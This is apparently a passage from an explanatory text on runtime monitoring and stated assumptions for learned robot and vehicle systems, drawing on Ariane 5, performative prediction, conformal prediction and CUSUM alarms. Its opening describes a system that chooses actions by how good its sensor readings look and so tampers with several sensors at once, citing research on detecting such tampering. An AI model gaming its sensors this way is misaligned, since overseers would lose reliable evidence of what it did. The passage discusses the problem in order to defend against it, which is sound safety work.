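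The redundancy relations described earlier are vulnerable for a similar reason. If a system chooses actions based on how good the sensor readings look, it may find an action that makes two sensors wrong at the same time while keeping the residual between them at zero.

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains how this can happen even if tampering is very rare among ordinary actions. It uses an analogy with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, a program picks a random number a below n and checks whether

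aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n

Every prime passes. A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

Below 1,000, the numbers that pass for every a are the 168 primes and 561. A number picked from these at random is almost certainly prime. But someone who asks for one between 500 and 1,000 that is divisible by 3 can only get 561, because no prime in that range is divisible by 3. Similarly, a good-looking camera image may be excellent evidence about an ordinary day in the vault but poor evidence about a plan that someone chose because it leads to such images.

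The center hopes that tampering always involves a different mechanism inside the predictive model, and that a program can detect the difference. The post's author puts the chance that some formal version of this is both true and sufficient at about 20%. Prime numbers offer some encouragement, because mathematicians have found tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, though for many years they knew the Fermat test and had no better one.

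A simpler option is to make the sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the task properly is easier than tampering. The center takes this option seriously but worries about depending on it, because the most capable systems would then behave well only as long as the defenders could secure the sensors against them.

### When people respond to the model

People may also change their behaviour because of what a model predicts or how a robot acts on those predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats this in general terms by drawing the data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the model in use, rather than from one fixed distribution as in ordinary learning.

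Suppose a driverless car predicts how often a pedestrian at the kerb will step out in front of it, and it drives more cautiously when that prediction is higher. Around human drivers, 10% step out. Pedestrians learn that the cautious cars give way, so the true rate becomes

y = 0.1 + 0.5 × θ

where θ is the predicted rate. A model trained on human traffic predicts 10%, but once the cars are in use the rate is 15%. Engineers retrain on the new data and predict 15%, the cars become more cautious, and the rate rises to 17.5%. Further rounds bring it towards 20%, where prediction and behaviour finally agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

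Each round of retraining halves the remaining error, because pedestrians' behavior changes half as much as the prediction does. If it changed more than the prediction, each round would increase the error. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with the curvature of the loss function. For squared error, as here, weakly enough means less than one for one.

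A stable model accurately predicts the behaviour it produces, but another model may have a lower error. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the person steps out and 0 otherwise. At the stable point of 20%, the average loss is 0.16. If the model predicted 0%, the car would show no caution, only 10% of people would step out, and the average loss would be 0.10. Predicting 0% gives the lowest error of any prediction, partly because the car's lack of caution makes people easier to predict, but it would make the car dangerous.

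Adding people's expectations to the state can restore the invariant. If the state includes how cautious the pedestrians believe the cars to be, one rule might describe how the pedestrians behave before and after the cars arrive. The model would then need data about those beliefs, which cameras don't measure.

Simulation captures part of how people respond to a driverless car. Waymo argues that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't react to what the driverless car does, so it uses simulated traffic that reacts. This traffic can reproduce reactions within one scene, such as braking when another car swerves. But pedestrians' confidence that the cars will stop grows over months, and a simulator includes this only if someone has modelled how habits change.

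### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one government policy can't be trusted to predict the effects of another. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that produced the data.

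The Phillips curve, mentioned earlier, shows the mechanism. Suppose that, in percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people expect inflation of 2%, and actual inflation varies around that figure. An economist who has no data on expectations would fit those years exactly with

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The government concludes from this that if it raises inflation to 4% permanently, unemployment should fall to 4%. That happens at first, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 4%, the two terms in the bracket cancel and unemployment returns to 5%. To hold unemployment at 4%, the government would have to keep inflation two points above what people expect, raising it to 6%, then 8%, and so on.

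The first equation held throughout, but the fitted one failed because it contained a constant that depended on the old policy. More data from the same years would not have revealed this, since expectations hardly varied during that time. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and the constraints they face, then work out how they would behave under the new policy. This still requires an assumption about how people form expectations, and their wants may change too.

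The designers of the driverless car face the same choice. They can try to model why pedestrians step out, or measure the response directly by running more cautious cars in some towns and less cautious cars in others. A trial of a few weeks might miss most of the effect, because pedestrians would still be learning how the cars behave.

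## Stating the assumption and checking it during use

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Two computers had stopped because a number was larger than their software could handle. That number had never been too large on Ariane 4, an older rocket that flew with almost the same equipment.

### The limit that nobody wrote down

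The computers were part of the inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. The software converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the horizontal bias passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

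The laws of motion were the same for both rockets, and the units were in working order, but the range of velocities had changed. Horizontal bias had stayed below the limit on every Ariane 4 flight, much as every box in a set of training data can weigh 2 kg.

The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no justification for this decision in the source code, and no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. A reviewer therefore had neither the limit nor the expected velocity to compare.

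The calculation aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Alignment assumes that the rocket is standing still, so during flight the software treated the rocket's real movement as sensor error.

The backup unit had the same hardware and software and measured the same flight, so it failed for the same reason, about a twentieth of a second before the active unit. The specification required the processor to shut down after any software exception. The designers had in mind random hardware faults, which a second unit can cover. After the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

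Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. They ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

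### What makes an assumption checkable

To make an assumption checkable, a designer has to name a variable, its permitted range, the evidence that it will stay in that range, the signal that would show it leaving, and the response. For Ariane 5, the variable was horizontal bias and the range was up to 32,767. The evidence should have been the predicted trajectory. The signal could have been a value close to the limit, and the response could have been to cap the value and continue, which would have been harmless because nothing used the value in flight.

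The Board recommended much of this, including a search of all flight software for implicit assumptions about the values that equipment supplies. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists the changes the agency planned, including switching off alignment after lift-off, preventing a fault from shutting down the processor, and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

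*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers that prove or claim guarantees for systems such as robots and vehicles. It includes only assumptions that some observation could show to be false, which excludes statements like "the environment behaves reasonably". One assumption it includes is that at most k of any m successive sensor readings are missing, which an engineer can check by counting.

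They found 423 assumptions and labelled each by subject. About 54% of the labels concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. So even researchers who prove guarantees rarely state their assumptions about sensing, although their results may depend on them.

### Operating conditions and contracts

Designers of driverless cars record many such limits in an operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines this as the conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work, such as certain places, times of day and kinds of road. Other industries now use the term too. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a railway example that allows the part in a camera image to be rotated by up to 30° either way and shifted by up to 5 mm.

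Under guidance from the University of York, developers of a driverless vehicle must show that it operates safely inside the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

A system can still fail inside its domain if the training data cover part of that domain poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it.

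*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) addresses whether designers should define the domain of a learned component by facts about the world or by properties of the input data. The input data alone aren't enough, since a hidden weight doesn't show in the images.

An assume-guarantee contract connects such limits to a promise. In the definition that *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) uses, a contract has three parts: a set of variables, the assumptions about the environment, and the behaviour that the system guarantees if those assumptions hold. For the box-pushing robot, using the simplified calculation from earlier, it might be:

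- Variables: the sideways offset of the centre of mass from the line of the push, and the angle the box turns
- Assumption: the offset is at most 5.8 mm
- Guarantee: a standard push of 10 N for 0.2 seconds turns the box by at most 5°

If an offset of 10 mm makes the box turn by more than 5°, the contract isn't violated, because its assumption was false. The engineers should then look at how people load the boxes. If the box turns that far with an offset of 3 mm, they should look at the robot or at the calculation behind the contract.

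Engineers can check the guarantee before deployment, but they can't confirm the assumptions until they know the environment, as *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out. Engineers therefore have to monitor the assumptions during use. The table gives possible entries for the robot.

| Variable | Range | Evidence | Signal of a breach | Response |
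|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of the centre of mass | Up to 5.8 mm | Test pushes with weights at measured offsets | The box turns more than 5° in one push | Withdraw the gripper and ask someone to check the load |
| Friction coefficient of the floor | 0.25 to 0.35 | Pull tests wherever the robot will work | A 2 kg reference box slides less than 4.6 cm or more than 10.4 cm after a standard push | Stop work in that area |
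| Camera position | Within 5 mm of its calibrated place | Test runs with the camera displaced by up to 5 mm | A mark painted on the table appears in the wrong part of the image | Recalibrate before the next push |

The friction test uses a reference box because a heavier load would also slide less far. The test has to be repeated often because it can't detect a spill that happens later in the day. Uneven friction could also make an ordinary box turn by more than 5°, but the robot should stop in either case. The engineers can then use the methods described earlier to find what changed.

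### Connecting monitors to a safety proof

Some assumptions cannot be checked conclusively with a single measurement. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each such assumption holds.

1. They prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions about its starting state, dynamics and sensors. To find suitable limits, they divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small cells and keep those where the proof succeeds.
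2. They build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on test data, so that assumptions rated 80% likely turn out to hold about 80% of the time.
3. They combine the ratings into one level of confidence that the proof applies.

If safety requires two independent assumptions with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is their product, 0.72. If the second rating falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.09. Averaging the ratings would still give 0.5, even though the proof almost certainly no longer applies.

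Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on a car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They measured how often a monitor gave a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one. For the car, the product did this 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the two monitors separately. For the underwater vehicle, it did so 82% of the time, compared with 80% and 66%.

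The product was sometimes overconfident, by up to about 18 percentage points in each system. Squaring it removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made almost no difference for the car. The test of the dynamics also allows for only limited sensor noise, so a faulty sensor can trigger it.

A false assumption doesn't always lead to an accident, because the conditions in the proof are sufficient for safety but may not be necessary. If they are much stricter than necessary, the monitor will often raise alarms when the system is safe.

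### Conformal prediction

Most recent monitors for learned robot policies score how unusual or unpromising a run looks, rather than testing a named assumption, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold from past runs.

Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

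The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, however poor, and does not cover detection. A monitor that gave every run a random score would have the same 5% false-alarm rate, but it would detect only 5% of failures.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a score for how unfamiliar recent observations are with a score for how scattered the policy's proposed actions are across many samples. The second score uses entropy instead of variance because a confident policy may propose going either left or right around an obstacle, and those actions have high variance even though they form two tight clusters. The method predicts failure only if both scores pass their thresholds, so a new view that the policy can handle doesn't cause an alarm by itself. The method calibrates both thresholds on successful runs.

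If the data shift, the new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution and new lighting raises all of them by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, even if the robot works as well as before. Other shifts may hide failures by lowering the scores of failing runs. A monitor calibrated this way therefore depends on the same assumption the engineers wanted it to check, that conditions stay the same.

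Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to reduce this problem by adding altered runs to the training and calibration data, with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with a policy called π0, but predicting failure in every run would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Adding altered runs doesn't restore the guarantee for changes that those runs don't include.

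### Is the alarm worth acting on?

Developers often report a monitor's false-alarm rate and its average detection time. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines detection time as an average over only the failures the monitor detects. A monitor that misses nine out of ten failures can still have a short detection time, so developers also need to report the share of failures detected.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) also calculated whether acting on the alarms would save anything. They ran two policies on the simulated variations in LIBERO-Plus. One of their monitors measures the time since the gripper last moved by more than 1 cm. They set its threshold on earlier runs to give a 5% false-alarm rate, and each alarm stopped the run and restarted the task.

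| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| False alarms in successful runs | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Highest false-alarm rate at which this monitor would break even | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| The same limit for a perfect, instant detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |

The limits are low because most runs succeed and a restart takes much more time than it saves. In 1,000 OpenVLA-OFT runs, about 137 fail and 863 succeed. The calculation counts one restart as the time of ten typical successful runs. A perfect detector would stop each of the 137 failing runs immediately and save the time of about 31 restarts. Each false alarm wastes the time of about 1.24 restarts, because the robot also has to repeat the task. The time saved would therefore offset only about 25 false alarms, or 2.9% of the successful runs.

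The real monitor gave its alarm at step 133 of 220 on average, so it saved the equivalent of about 11 restarts, but its 63 false alarms wasted the equivalent of about 78.

Another monitor, which used the policy's internal activations, was also set for a 5% false-alarm rate but averaged 26.5% on new tasks. No monitor clearly reduced costs on the main tests. In a harder test where 34% of runs failed, the activation-based monitor reduced costs slightly because there were more failures to stop.

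These results depend on how the robot responds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried a short scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, sometimes lowers and opens the gripper, and then backs away before continuing. This reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT, 14 reached a point where continuing would have succeeded at least half the time. That number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery was also an option.

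All the failures in this study were simulated runs that timed out, and none damaged anything. If a failure could injure someone, it would be worth accepting far more false alarms. The time limit also makes detection look easier than it is. Every failed run lasts 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could perfectly separate the complete failed runs from the successful ones.

### One alarm in numbers

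A cumulative-sum test can detect a small but lasting change in prediction errors. At each reading, the program subtracts the normal average error and divides by the normal standard deviation to get y. It then updates two sums:

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + y − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − y − k)

A two-sided CUSUM chart raises an alarm if either of its sums exceeds the threshold h. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up in the sums, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

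Suppose a world model predicts how far a box moves, and its errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm. After a spill, the box moves about 2 mm farther than predicted at each reading. The upper sum is zero when the spill occurs.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (mm) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
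| y | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Upper sum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading. A simpler rule that triggers on a single error of more than three standard deviations, or 6 mm, would not have raised an alarm by then.

The table compares the average time to an alarm for the two rules at ten readings a second, using the run lengths in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

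| Shift in the average error | Cumulative sum | Single error beyond three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 47 s | 37 s |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3.8 s | 15.5 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.0 s | 4.4 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |

A false alarm every 465 readings means about 77 an hour for this robot, though the same rate may be tolerable in a factory that takes one measurement an hour. Raising h to 10 would reduce the robot's false alarms to roughly one every two hours, by a standard approximation, but would increase the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from one second to two. The extra second is probably worth it for a slow arm pushing a box, but a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel another 30 metres in that time.

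These figures assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed. If glare affects the camera for a whole second, ten successive errors may all be high, and false alarms will be more common than the table suggests. Engineers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs of their own robot.

The program can also estimate how large the shift is. In the example, the upper sum was above zero for ten readings, and the formula in the chapter gives

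0 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 5.5 / 10 = 2.1 mm

If the robot's task can tolerate an average error of 3 mm, engineers may only need to schedule an inspection. The test can detect a real change that is too small to matter, so the response should depend on the tolerance as well as the alarm.

The normal average should also stay fixed at its design-time value, so that the test can detect slow wear. After a repair, engineers can start both sums at h/2 in case the repair didn't work. This reduces the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but raises the false alarm rate from one every 465 readings to one every 430.

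### A fallback that does not share the assumption

*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes a common arrangement called the simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a high-performance controller to a safer one. Switching helps only if the safer controller still works when the monitored assumption is false. If the robot's model is wrong about friction, a second network trained on the same dry floor is a poor fallback, for the same reason that the second inertial unit was.

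Withdrawing the gripper and locking the arm's joints is better, because neither depends on the friction under the box. But if the box is on a ramp, it may slide once the gripper lets go, so this fallback needs its own entry in the table, with "level floor" as one of its assumptions. A fallback that relies on human help works only if someone is free to answer, which was not always true during the San Francisco blackout.

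The monitor may depend on the same assumption as the model. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves neural detectors out of its method because a learned detector would need its own operational design domain. A reference box or a painted mark on the table is a cruder check, but an engineer can list the ways it might fail.

The fallback also has to work from wherever the robot is when the alarm goes off. If an arm pushes a box at 10 cm per second and it takes one second on average to detect that the assumption has failed, the box travels about 10 cm before the alarm, and sometimes much farther. A robot working near the edge of a table needs at least that much room between the box and the edge, plus the distance the box slides after the arm stops.

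Stopping isn't always safe either. No one can repair a rocket in flight, and the Ariane unit could not recalculate the rocket's orientation after a restart. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board therefore recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. This works only if the receiving computer can distinguish an estimate from a diagnostic message, which Ariane 5's main computer could not do.

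After an alarm, engineers need to find out which entry in the table was wrong. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did, along with the versions of the model and simulator. Ariane 5 was set up to transmit failure details only from the first inertial unit to fail, so investigators had to recover the other unit from the mangrove swamp and savanna where the wreckage fell before they could examine it.
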